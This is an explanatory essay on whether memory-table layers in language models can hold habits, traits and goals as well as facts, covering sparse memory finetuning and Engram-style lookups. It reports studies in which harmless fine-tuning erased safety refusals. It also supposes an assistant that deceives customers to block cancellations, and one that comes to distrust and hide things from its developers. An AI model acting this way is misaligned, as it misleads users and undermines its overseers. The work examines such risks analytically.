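# Whether Key-Value Memory Layers Can Store Dispositions as Well as Facts

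## Why learning after release might be confined to a memory

A language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, picking one, adding it to the end and repeating the process. A chat assistant is a language model trained to write the assistant's replies in a conversation. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally stop adjusting the weights before release, so the model keeps answering from what its training text contained, even as that information becomes outdated. Continual learning is the study of how to let a released model take in new information without losing what it could already do.

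One proposal from this research is to give the model a large table of vectors (lists of numbers). The model reads only a few of them for each word, and later learning changes only the table. Proponents have designed and tested these tables mainly for facts. It is much less clear whether such a table could also come to hold a habit, a personality trait or a goal.

### How a model arrives at an address

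Suppose a firm uses an assistant whose training text gave the firm's address as Harbour Street, and the firm then moves to Mill Lane. An employee types "Our office is in" for the model to complete.

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector for each. In the small model used in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), this vector has 2,048 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of similar blocks, 22 in that model. Each block reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than overwriting it, a late layer can use anything an earlier one added.

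Each block of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains two layers. Attention comes first and moves information between positions: at the token "in", it can bring over from the earlier tokens that the sentence concerns an office, and whose. The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, comes next and works on each position by itself. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, give its standard form:

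FFN(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁x)

Here x is the vector at one position, W₁ is a matrix of weights that maps it to a longer vector, σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry (without it the two matrices would reduce to one), and W₂ is a second matrix that maps the result back to the original length. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Harbour" gets the highest score. The address is spread across a great many weights, which the model also uses when somebody asks for a recipe.

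The easy way to tell the model about the move is to put the notice in front of the question. Attention then copies "Mill Lane" from the notice to where the model needs it, and the weights don't change. According to *User as Engram* (Li, 2026), most deployed assistants handle personal facts in roughly this way. They keep notes or a searchable index outside the model and paste the relevant lines into the prompt. In a conversation without the notice, though, the model goes back to placing the office in Harbour Street. Lin and colleagues accept that this sort of retrieval is the natural solution for facts today. But they also want a model that can, for example, get better at coding by learning from its mistakes and from feedback, and they doubt that looking up old episodes is enough for that.

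### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller body of new text. The trainer gives the model the sentence "The office is now in Mill Lane" and computes the loss, which measures how improbable each token was under the model. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the sentence more probable. After enough steps on enough rewordings, the model completes "Our office is in" with "Mill".

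Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains fewer weights by freezing the original matrices and adding a trainable correction to each, which is the product of two narrow matrices. A feed-forward matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 entries has about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 32, where the narrow matrices are 32 entries wide, has about 330,000.

The correction applies to every token that passes through the matrix, whatever the token is about, so training fewer numbers does not make the change local. Li trained a LoRA on a single fact and compared the residual stream before and after. It had shifted at every position in every layer, and it had also shifted for the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is". Li then trained a separate adapter on the facts of each of 20 invented users, and the average loss on unrelated web text more than tripled.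 The base model was small, at 1.2 billion weights, which affects how much harm a user would notice. On larger, instruction-trained models, the adapters still acted everywhere, but they worsened answers to indirect questions for at most a fifth of users.

### Forgetting what the model knew, and how it behaved

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model is trained on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described it in neural networks in 1989. Lin and colleagues give the usual explanation, that developers optimise one set of weights over a model's whole life, so new training interferes with everything the model learned earlier unless the trainer mixes the old material in with the new.

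In their own test, they taught a model of 1.3 billion weights a thousand trivia facts one after another, rewording each fact enough times to fill a training step. Throughout, they repeatedly tested the model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions outside the training. Its score fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning and by 71 per cent with LoRA.

Losses this large are not inevitable. A table of earlier work in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) includes a comparison by Haque in which some models degraded sharply while others barely changed. It also lists a study in which Kotha and colleagues claim that fine-tuning skews how the model identifies its task, but that its abilities survive.

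*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) reports a result that fits this claim. Wu trained one LoRA on word inflection in seven languages in turn, from Northern Sami to Amharic, a task in which the model must output only the inflected word. The model solved 71 of 128 problems from a standard mathematics test before this training and 32 after it. The number of answers in which the checking program could find no final result rose from 56 to 96, an increase about as large as the drop in solved problems. Wu thinks the drop reflects a change in the model's habits of formatting and ending its answers at least as much as a change in its mathematics.

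Safety training can be forgotten in the same way. Before release, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, typically by showing it harmful prompts paired with refusals or by training it towards the answers that people prefer. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this as the first task in a sequence and whatever a customer trains later as the second, so a loss of refusals counts as forgetting. They safety-trained LLaMA2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 examples and then used LoRA to fine-tune it on school mathematics problems. It then gave unsafe answers to 66 per cent of the harmful prompts in three test sets. When the second task was judging the sentiment of film reviews instead, the figure was only 6 per cent.

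Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that complied with none of the harmful requests in their test. After they fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless instructions, it complied with 85.7 per cent of those requests. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, fell from 66 to 52 per cent. Guo and colleagues call this loss of general ability mild, which understates a fourteen-point drop, but the model did lose far more of its refusals than of its general ability. Fine-tuning with LoRA slowed the loss of refusals but didn't stop it, with compliance at 24.5 per cent after 100 examples and 58.8 per cent after 5,000.

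The model could apparently still recognise harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero, and making the reply begin with words such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 85.7 per cent to about 35 without any training. Guo and colleagues also copied the residual stream after the last layer, at the point where the reply begins, from the model before the harmless training into the model after it. This restored 96.9 per cent of the original lead of refusing words over complying ones. They conclude that the internal signs of a harmful request survive and that the fine-tuning disrupts a late step that turns those signs into a refusal. These results come from open models of 7 to 8 billion weights and may not carry over to much larger ones, but they show that a model can keep most of what it knows about a subject and still act quite differently on it.

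Rehearsal helps. In the school-mathematics case, Alssum and colleagues mixed 250 stored safety examples into the customer's data, along with a record of how the safe model had scored them. Unsafe answers dropped from 66 to 0.5 per cent, with a small loss in mathematics performance. But somebody has to keep the old material and replay it with every update. Lin and colleagues object that the amount of material to rehearse grows with the model's experience, and that models now go through so many rounds of training before release that rehearsing all of them has become difficult to get right.

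### Freezing everything but the table

If the trouble comes from writing new things into weights that everything else uses, the alternative is to write them somewhere else. Lin and colleagues replaced one feed-forward layer in the middle of their model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which the model reads a few dozen for each token. When new text arrives, they change only the slots that the model reads often for this text and rarely for ordinary text. All the other weights, the backbone, stay frozen. The model learned the thousand trivia facts as well as it had with the other methods, and its score on Natural Questions fell by 11 per cent. For the firm in Mill Lane, this would mean changing several hundred slots that the model reads for "our office" and its rewordings, and leaving alone the weights that produce recipes and refusals.

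Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern after putting memory layers into a released model with half a billion weights. But their fully fine-tuned model learned the new facts poorly, which weakens the comparison.

Some newer models have a built-in memory in which the last few tokens directly select the slots. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) give DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as examples and try to correct facts in this memory while keeping the backbone fixed. Their opening example, a man called Alex who changes employer, is essentially the same as the office move. Wu generalizes the idea into a rule that any model that has to keep learning online should write new knowledge only into the memory table.

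The evidence for that rule is a comparison on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, again with the seven inflection tasks. Wu measured how far the model's vectors for general mathematics questions had moved from their original values by the end of the chain. They had moved by 97 per cent with a single LoRA trained throughout, by 64 per cent with a fresh LoRA merged into the weights after each task, and by 26 per cent with changes to the table alone. With the table, the shift was already 25 per cent after the first language and hardly grew after that. The model with the altered table solved 68 of the 128 mathematics problems, down from 71, and still solved every programming problem it had solved before. All seven tasks together changed 0.21 per cent of the table's rows, and an operator could inspect those rows or restore their old values.

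The table learned the harder languages much less well than LoRA did. In Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test words right, against 31 or 32 with LoRA. Learning later languages also damaged its knowledge of earlier ones about as much as it did in the single LoRA. Wu ran the main comparison with only one random seed, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Freezing the backbone should also preserve the model's trained behavior while its knowledge is updated, if refusals, manners and working habits are stored there. Neither Wu nor Lin and colleagues test this. They measure question answering, common-sense completion, mathematics and code, and a model's scores on all of these could stay the same while its refusals or tone changed.

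Freezing a layer also doesn't guarantee that its output stays the same, because the output depends on the input. The memory adds its vectors to the residual stream, which every later layer reads. In Wu's model the table is at the second layer, and the vectors for mathematics questions had shifted by 36 per cent at the top layer, although no weight above the table had been altered. Wu's proof that the model processes a text exactly as before covers only texts that use none of the altered rows.

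After release, users' messages might teach the firm's model more than the new address. They could also teach it to copy the director into every reply about deliveries, or to be short with people who ask the same thing twice. Li deliberately stores each user's facts in table rows and the general skill of reasoning about them in one shared adapter, but this design choice does not establish that the rows can hold only facts. Lin and colleagues name coding from experience, which goes beyond storing facts, as a goal for later work. This leaves open whether a store built and tested for facts holds only facts.

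If the memory table stores only facts, a developer could let a released model keep learning and check mainly for factual errors in what it learns. If the table can also store dispositions, any update to it could change conduct that the developer had tested before release, even though the backbone's weights stayed fixed.

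## What counts as a fact and what counts as a disposition

A firm's address is a fact, while a tendency to be short with people who ask the same thing twice is a disposition. Much of what an assistant could learn from its users is harder to classify. "This user is allergic to nuts" is stated as a fact, like the address, but an assistant that learns it properly will also suggest different recipes. Classifying such cases requires definitions that a tester can apply to a model.

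### Facts

Researchers who study facts in language models commonly write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), which stands for a subject, a relation and an object. In the address, the subject is the firm's office, the relation is "is in" and the object is Mill Lane. Let Q(s, r) be the set of prompts that ask for relation r of subject s, in any wording, and let P(o | q) be the probability that the model answers prompt q with o. Then the model holds the fact (s, r, o) when

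P(o | q) is close to 1 for nearly every q in Q(s, r).

A model has learned a fact if it supplies the fact's object however the question is worded. A model that completes "Our office is in" correctly but wrongly answers "Which street are you on?" with "Harbour Street" has learned a string of words but not yet the fact.

A triple is also true or false. Ryle (1949) pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* that one can ask for a person's grounds for accepting a proposition but not for their grounds for being skilful at cards. The firm can check Mill Lane against its lease. It can ask whether replying curtly is wise, but a habit of replying curtly is neither true nor false.

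### Dispositions

An update gives a model a disposition if it makes a class of actions more likely over a class of contexts. Call the contexts C and the actions A, and write P_old and P_new for the probabilities before and after the update. The model has gained a disposition to do A in C when

the average over all c in C of [P_new(A | c) − P_old(A | c)] is at least δ,

where δ is a margin that the tester fixes beforehand so that chance differences don't count. Suppose C contains all messages that repeat an earlier question, and A all replies that a reader would call curt. If 3 in 100 such replies were curt before an update and 40 in 100 are curt after it, the update has written a disposition, although most replies are still polite.

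Philosophers have often defined dispositions without probabilities. On the simple conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) attributes to Ryle among others, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break if somebody struck it. But a fragile glass in thick packing would survive the blow, and it still seems fragile. The analysis also doesn't explain how one glass can be more fragile than another. Manley and Wasserman therefore propose that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the situations in which something strikes it.

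The definition for models follows theirs and has the same main difficulty, which is deciding which cases count and how much weight each one gets. For a model, this comes down to the choice of test prompts. An update might make the model curt only with people who complain, and a thousand test replies would show no change in tone if none of the prompts included a complaint. An instruction to be courteous, placed in front of every conversation, may act as packing and hide a curtness that returns when somebody deletes the instruction. Forcing the first words of a reply can do the reverse and bring out behavior the model wouldn't otherwise show, as when Guo and colleagues got refusals back by starting replies with "I'm sorry".

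Taken literally, this definition also covers facts, since a model that learns the office's address becomes more likely to answer "Mill Lane" to questions about the office. The word "disposition" is useful for tendencies that go beyond supplying the object of a triple when asked.

### Habits, persona traits and goals

A habit is a disposition to respond in one way to one kind of cue, as when an assistant copies the director into every reply about deliveries. Ryle calls such dispositions single-track because they take nearly the same form each time, and he gives the example of a man who smokes a pipe.

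Persona traits are ways of behaving that run across topics. Ryle writes that to show the particular pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to describe what she did, said and felt in a thousand different situations, because no single reaction amounted to it. Similarly, a curt assistant may leave out a greeting in one reply and an explanation in another, and no list of phrases would capture its curtness. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, an essay on Ryle's book, adds that he knew better than to define vanity or wittiness by inputs and outputs. This is a fair objection to the formula above, which assumes that somebody can say which actions belong to A. In practice, testers give a judge, a person or another model, a written description of the trait and let it decide. They can then score curtness, but the score depends on what the judge considers curt.

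A goal is an end that the model pursues by whatever means the situation offers. For example, a telephone company's assistant might come to work against cancellations. It offers one customer a discount, tells another that the cancellation form is out of order and keeps changing the subject with a third. These actions share a result but no wording or tone. The result has become more probable, and it stays that way when somebody blocks the means that the assistant has been using. A tester could take away the assistant's power to give discounts and see whether it tries something else, which it would not do if it only had a habit of offering discounts.

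### Skills and stored preferences

Practice at algebra makes correct solutions more likely over a class of problems, so a skill also fits the formula for a disposition. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement (2026)* informally states the usual distinction, that a capability is what a system can do and a propensity is what it tends to do. A model with the skill of writing curtly does so when a user asks, whereas a curt model writes that way without being asked.

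The two also differ in how they affect success. More skill at algebra never makes an algebra problem harder, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build their measurements on this. They give the standard model for a capability as

P(success) = S(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's level of ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failing to succeeding, and S an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

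P(success) = k · S(a(θ − l)) · S(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits the task allows, and k scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only when θ is between l and u. One of their examples is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of one half, and 500 dollars with a probability of one in a hundred. The second option pays the most on average, at 15 dollars. A system that is too risk-seeking picks the 500 dollars, and one that is too risk-averse picks the 10.

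They tested this on six families of language models, which they had pushed towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to make claims about things one knows nothing about. They kept the tasks easy so that lack of skill would not explain the failures. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone.

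Another of their examples shows how a test can miss a tendency. A system that likes red has to choose the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, even a slight liking for red leads it to the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds 200, only a strong liking does. Likewise, an assistant that slightly prefers one supplier would still choose correctly when one offer is clearly better, so only close calls would reveal the preference.

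Skill and habit can be hard to tell apart on a real test. Wu, for example, attributed the drop in mathematics at least as much to formatting habits as to lost skill.

A stored preference counts as a fact, though the word "preference" makes it easy to confuse with a disposition. "Anna prefers short replies" is a triple whose subject is Anna, and it's true or false of her. The assistant's tendency to write her short replies is a disposition. The assistant could correctly say what sort of replies Anna likes and still send her four paragraphs, or it could write to her briefly without being able to say what she likes.

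### How far an item reaches

Two measures help to compare items as different as an address and a manner. Trigger width is the share of ordinary conversations in which the item changes what the model is likely to write. To estimate it, a tester takes a large sample of conversations and goes through the replies token by token, comparing the model with the item to the model without it. At each point c in a reply the difference is

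d(c) = ½ Σ |P_with(y | c) − P_without(y | c)|,

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the item swaps all the likely next tokens for others. The trigger width is the share of conversations in which d exceeds a small threshold, say 0.1, at some point.

Output width is the number of different tokens that the item makes more likely. To measure it, the tester adds up each token's probability gains over the whole sample, then finds the smallest number of tokens that account for 90% of the total gain.

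The address scores low on both trigger width and output width. It matters only in the few conversations that mention the office, and the gain is limited to "Mill", "Lane" and perhaps a postcode. A company slogan at the end of every reply has the maximum trigger width but a tiny output width. Curtness scores high on both. The campaign against cancellations has a small trigger width but a large output width, because it affects few conversations but changes each of them a great deal. Neither number identifies the kind of item, since a clumsy update that damages the model everywhere would score as high as a change of personality. But trigger width is directly relevant to sparse memory finetuning, which selects slots that the model seldom reads when processing ordinary text.

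### Knowing that and knowing how

Much of the philosophy here goes back to Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is the case, such as that the Romans had a camp in a certain place, and knowing how to do something, such as prune a tree. He attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a person acts intelligently by first considering a rule and then carrying it out. A boy can learn chess by watching others without ever hearing the rules, and someone who can recite all the rules but can't make the moves doesn't know how to play.

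Ryle's main argument is a regress. Considering a rule is itself something one can do sensibly or stupidly. A man about to swim out to a drowning person has to think of a relevant rule and not of a cooking recipe. If every sensible act needed an earlier sensible act of considering a rule, nobody could ever start.

If a slot in a table of facts supplies "replies to Anna should be short", the rest of the model still has to apply that rule when Anna writes, and it has to be able to write a short reply. If Ryle is right, a stored rule affects conduct only through a competence that isn't itself a stored rule. In a model trained to follow instructions, the backbone already has much of that competence, so a small addition to the table might be enough to change how the model behaves.

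Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject the distinction and argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Roughly, someone who knows how to swim knows, in a practical manner, that some way of moving is a way for them to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* notes that Ryle's regress doesn't refute everyone on their side, because it counts against separate acts of considering a truth but not against the view that a state of grasping one makes the difference. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, reports that it remains highly contested. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, it would not follow that a table of triples could hold a skill, because their account depends mostly on the practical manner of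 knowing, which a subject, a relation and an object don't capture.

Ryle also treated believing as dispositional. A skater may insist that the ice will hold, but if he keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle, he has his doubts. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) developed this into a theory on which believing something is having a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and draw conclusions. Someone who sincerely affirms the intellectual equality of the races but often acts otherwise has only part of the pattern, and *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes such a belief as "in-between".

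Representationalists hold instead that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it that plays the right part in one's thinking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a theory of this kind in *Against dispositionalism*. The two views call for different tests of a language model, whether or not it has beliefs. A representationalist would look inside the model for something that stands for Mill Lane, whereas a dispositionalist would watch what the model does about Mill Lane in many situations. Answering questions correctly is enough to meet the definition of a fact, but it is only one part of the pattern a dispositionalist looks for. An assistant could give the right address when asked and still draft an invitation that sends the guests to Harbour Street.

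### Two kinds of human memory

Psychologists distinguish declarative memory, which holds facts and events that a person can report, from procedural memory, which holds skills and habits that show in performance. Much of the evidence comes from people with amnesia. Henry Molaison could form almost no new declarative memories after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. His tracing improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done it before. Critics of intellectualism draw on patients like him in the argument from cognitive science, which has its own section in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*.

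People, then, can learn a skill without the system that stores facts. Brain anatomy separates declarative from procedural memory in people, but nothing comparable decides what goes into a slot of a model's memory table. Training writes whatever makes the new text more probable, so the table and the backbone don't necessarily correspond to declarative and procedural memory. The psychological distinction also has no obvious place for goals or for most personality traits, which are neither reportable facts nor practised skills.

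### Hard cases

"Recommend brand X when asked about cars" is a habit with a narrow trigger and a narrow output, but it's also very close to a fact. The triple (best make of car, is, X) would produce the same answers, so a tester who only asked for recommendations couldn't tell the two apart. The difference would show if the user needed a van and X made none. A model that treats the triple as an opinion about cars can take this into account and name another make, while the bare habit still produces X. If the model instead argues that the user doesn't need a van, the disposition begins to look like a goal.

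"Be brief with this user" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, but it can be reworded as a fact about what the user prefers. Whether it counts as a disposition depends on whether the replies get shorter. For an assistant that serves only this user, the trigger width is close to its maximum. The output width could still be small, because a crude way to shorten replies is to raise the probability of the single token that ends the reply.

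"This user is allergic to nuts" is a fact, but it also makes some actions more likely, such as suggesting a cake without almonds or asking how a restaurant's kitchen handles nuts before recommending it. These actions depend on the stored fact, so if somebody corrects "nuts" to "shellfish", the model's recipes should change along with its answers. If the model now says "shellfish" but still leaves out the almonds, it has picked up a separate habit. Its actions also depend on dispositions elsewhere in the model, since an assistant bent on harming the user would use the same fact to choose foods that contain nuts.

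Refusing dangerous requests is an unusual disposition. Its trigger width is small because such requests are rare in ordinary use, but they come from many subjects, from chemistry to computer security. The refusals themselves often begin with the same few words. The disposition also has an ideal band, because a model that refuses too readily turns away harmless questions. It depends on facts too, because a model has to know that two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed before it can recognize the danger in a request to mix them. If an entry in the table falsely stated that the gas was harmless, the model could give a dangerous answer even if its tendency to refuse were intact.

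"This assistant distrusts its makers" is the hardest sentence to classify as a fact or a disposition. It has a subject, a relation and an object, and a model could store it as the answer to one question without acting any differently. It could also become a trait, if the model started to doubt whatever its developers told it, or a goal, if the model tried to keep things from them. Unlike the sentence about nuts, it describes the behavior of the system that stores it, so a model that began to act on it would make it true. In some experiments, training a model on plain statements has changed its behavior, so a developer can't assume that such an entry will affect only the answer to one question.

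## How a key-value memory layer reads and is written

How an entry in a memory table can affect a model's conduct depends on when the model reads it and what the reading adds to the residual stream. Lin and Wu both wrote into tables, but their models find rows differently. In the layer Lin and colleagues trained, the model computes a query and looks for matching keys, whereas in Wu's model the last few tokens determine the rows, whatever the rest of the text is about.

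### One lookup, step by step

Lin and colleagues took their layer from *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024). Like the feed-forward layer it replaces, it processes each token position separately. Each slot i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both trainable vectors. Attention also compares a query with keys and mixes values, but it computes its keys and values from the current text instead of storing them as model weights.

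Let x be the residual stream at one position. The layer turns it into a query with a trainable matrix,

q = W_q x,

and scores each slot by the inner product kᵢ · q, the sum of the products of their entries. A long query that points in the same direction as the key gives a high score. The layer keeps only the best few slots (call this set I) and ignores the rest of the table. A softmax turns the scores in I into positive weights that add up to 1,

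sᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / Σ exp(kⱼ · q), with j running over I,

and the layer mixes the values of those slots in these proportions:

y = Σ sᵢ vᵢ, with i running over I.

Berges and colleagues add a gate, which is a second vector that the layer computes from x and multiplies with y entry by entry (written ⊙):

output = W_o (y ⊙ silu(W_g x)), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function silu(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is very negative, so the gate can strengthen an entry of y or reduce it to almost 0. The matrix W_o maps the result to a vector with as many entries as x. The layer adds this vector to x and passes the sum to the next block.

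Suppose a toy layer has four slots and reads two of them. The firm's employee has typed "Our office is in", and the residual stream at "in" is x = (1, 2). The first number counts towards "Mill" as the next word and the second towards "Harbour", so "Harbour" is ahead at this point. For simplicity, W_q leaves x unchanged, so the query is also (1, 2).

| Slot | Key | Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
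| 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | 3 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (−3, 1) | −1 | not read |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (5, 5) | −2 | not read |

The weighted sum is y = 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54). If W_g turns x into (2, −1), silu gives the gate (1.76, −0.27), and the gated sum is (5.15, −0.14). If W_o changes nothing, the layer adds this to x and the residual stream becomes (6.15, 1.86). "Mill" is now well ahead. The large value in slot 4 had no effect because the query did not select it.

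The softmax compares the selected scores only with one another, so the weights add up to 1 even when the best key in the table fits the query badly. With the query (−1, −2), the toy layer would read slots 4 and 3 with the same weights, 0.73 and 0.27. The gate has to suppress any irrelevant value, but in this design it is computed from x, without using the retrieved value.

### Finding the best keys among a million

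A real table has far more slots. Lin and colleagues used about a million, and Berges and colleagues went up to 64 million. Comparing the query with a million keys at every token would be slow, and the usual shortcuts need an index that has to be rebuilt as training changes the keys. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) solved this in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* by building each key from two halves.

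For a table of 1,048,576 slots, the layer stores two lists of 1,024 half-keys. Every pair with one half-key from each list is the key of one slot, and 1,024 × 1,024 gives the full number. The layer also cuts the query into halves, q₁ and q₂, and the score of the slot with half-keys a and b is then

q₁ · a + q₂ · b.

To find the best 32 slots, the layer finds the best 32 half-keys in each list, adds the scores of every pair across the two lists, and keeps the 32 highest of the 1,024 sums. This never misses one of the best 32 slots, because any slot that uses a half-key ranked 33rd or lower has at least 32 rivals with the same other half and a better score. The search takes 2,048 half-length comparisons instead of a million full-length ones, and Lample and colleagues put the reduction at about a factor of a thousand. The toy layer's keys are also built from halves, with 1 or 0 in the first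 place and 1 or −1 in the second.

Adjusting a half-key in later training would change when the model reads 1,024 slots, because each half-key is part of the keys of that many slots. Adjusting a value changes the content of one slot and leaves all the addresses as they were.

### How much of the table one token touches

Memory layers usually have several heads, which search the same table separately. Each head has its own query matrix and half-keys, but all the heads share one set of values, and the layer sums their outputs. Lample and colleagues saw very little overlap between the slots that different heads picked for the same input.

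The layer in Lin and colleagues has four heads, each head reads 32 slots, and each value has 1,024 entries. They count 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 active parameters, against about 50 million in the feed-forward layer that the memory replaced, but that count covers only one head. All four heads together read up to 128 slots per token, or 131,072 numbers, which is still under 0.3 per cent of the old layer. The count also leaves out the query and gate matrices. W_g and W_o have about two million entries each in a model of this width, and they act on every token, as ordinary weights do, so only the values are sparse in the sense that the method needs.

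Berges and colleagues let several layers at different depths share one table. In their tests, three such layers did better than one, but replacing more than three feed-forward layers made the model worse. All the layers that share a table can read whatever later training writes into a slot, although the residual stream carries different information at each depth.

### Ordinary feed-forward layers as memories

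Lample and colleagues call their memory analogous to a feed-forward layer that is sparse and has a very large hidden state. The comparison also works in the other direction. In the feed-forward formula, FFN(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁x), write kᵢ for row i of W₁ and vᵢ for column i of W₂, and it becomes

FFN(x) = Σ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ, with i running over all the rows.

Each row of the first matrix acts as a key, the matching column of the second acts as its value, and σ turns the key's score into a weight on the value. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They found that keys tend to respond to recognisable patterns in text, which are shallow in the lower layers and more semantic in the upper layers. They also found that each value, especially in the upper layers, tends to favour words likely to follow its key's pattern.

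If the four toy slots made up a feed-forward layer, with a σ that replaces negative numbers with zero, the output would be 3 × (4, 0) + 2 × (0, 2) = (12, 4). The weights no longer add up to 1, so a better match gives a bigger output, and a token that matches no key gets almost no output. Every slot with a positive score contributes, however many there are, and training adjusts all of them.

The biggest difference between a feed-forward layer and a memory layer is the number of slots. A feed-forward layer of the size that Lin and colleagues replaced has 8,192 keys for every text the model processes, so few of them are likely to concern only the firm's office. A memory layer has over a hundred times as many. Both layers add a weighted sum of learned vectors to the residual stream, and neither formula restricts what those vectors can represent.

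### Tables that the last few words address

Conditional memory finds rows without a search. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called Engram, which uses a fixed calculation on the most recent tokens to get the row numbers.

At the position of "in" in "Our office is in", the last two tokens are "is in", the last three are "office is in", and the last four are the whole phrase. These runs of n tokens are called n-grams. Engram first maps tokens that differ only in trivial ways, such as capital letters or a leading space, to the same number. It then feeds each n-gram to a hash function, which multiplies the token numbers by fixed constants and combines the products into a row number. The hash has no trainable parameters, so the same n-gram leads to the same rows in every text.

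Different n-grams sometimes lead to the same row. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 99,092 distinct tokens after the merging, which allows about 9.8 billion pairs, but each table has only about 16 million rows. Engram therefore keeps several tables for each n-gram length, each with its own hash. Two n-grams that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others, so their full sets of rows still differ. The model joins all the rows it reads into one long vector e.

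Since e depends only on those few tokens, it is the same whether the text concerns this firm's office or somebody else's. The rest of the context comes in through the gate. Two trainable matrices turn e into a key and a value, k = W_K e and v = W_V e, and the gate compares the key with the residual stream h at that position:

α = sigmoid( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d ).

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the number of entries in the vector, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model adds αv to the residual stream. In the original design, a small step first mixes in neighbouring positions. If the retrieved key fits the context poorly, α is close to 0 and the value contributes almost nothing.

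Unlike the gate in the learned-query layer, Engram's gate is a single number for everything retrieved at a position, cannot amplify the retrieved content or change its sign, and depends on that content as well as on the context. Context affects a learned-query memory mostly by choosing the slots, but in Engram the choice of slots is fixed and context can only adjust how strongly their content contributes.

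When the row numbers depend only on the text, a server can fetch the rows before the model starts to compute, and it can keep the tables in ordinary memory instead of the scarce memory on the accelerator chips. Cheng and colleagues report that doing this with a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3 per cent. An operator can also list the rows that the layer will read for a given sentence without running the model. With a learned-query layer, the operator has to run the model up to that layer first.

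### What the gate does in practice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, recorded the gates of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash while it processed the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?". The gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers", which is at most about a quarter of full strength. In a sample of 115 million tokens, the rows for the two tokens ending at "The" had come up about half a million times, and the rows for pairs ending within the novel's title had come up at most 15 times. Across 4,000 such questions, gates also tended to be small for common phrases and larger for rare names.

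The gate for the same row also varies with context. In the second of the model's two memory layers, a row that the model reads for "a good" had a gate energy (the sum of the squared gates) of 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason". Chen and colleagues then compared strong and weak readings of each row that came up at least 20 times in a set of reading passages. In the second memory layer, a row's 90th-percentile reading typically had 4.3 times the gate energy of its 10th-percentile reading, compared with 2.0 times in the first. The ratio is probably smaller in the first memory layer because that layer sits in the second block, where the residual stream has been through only one round of attention and holds little about the wider context.

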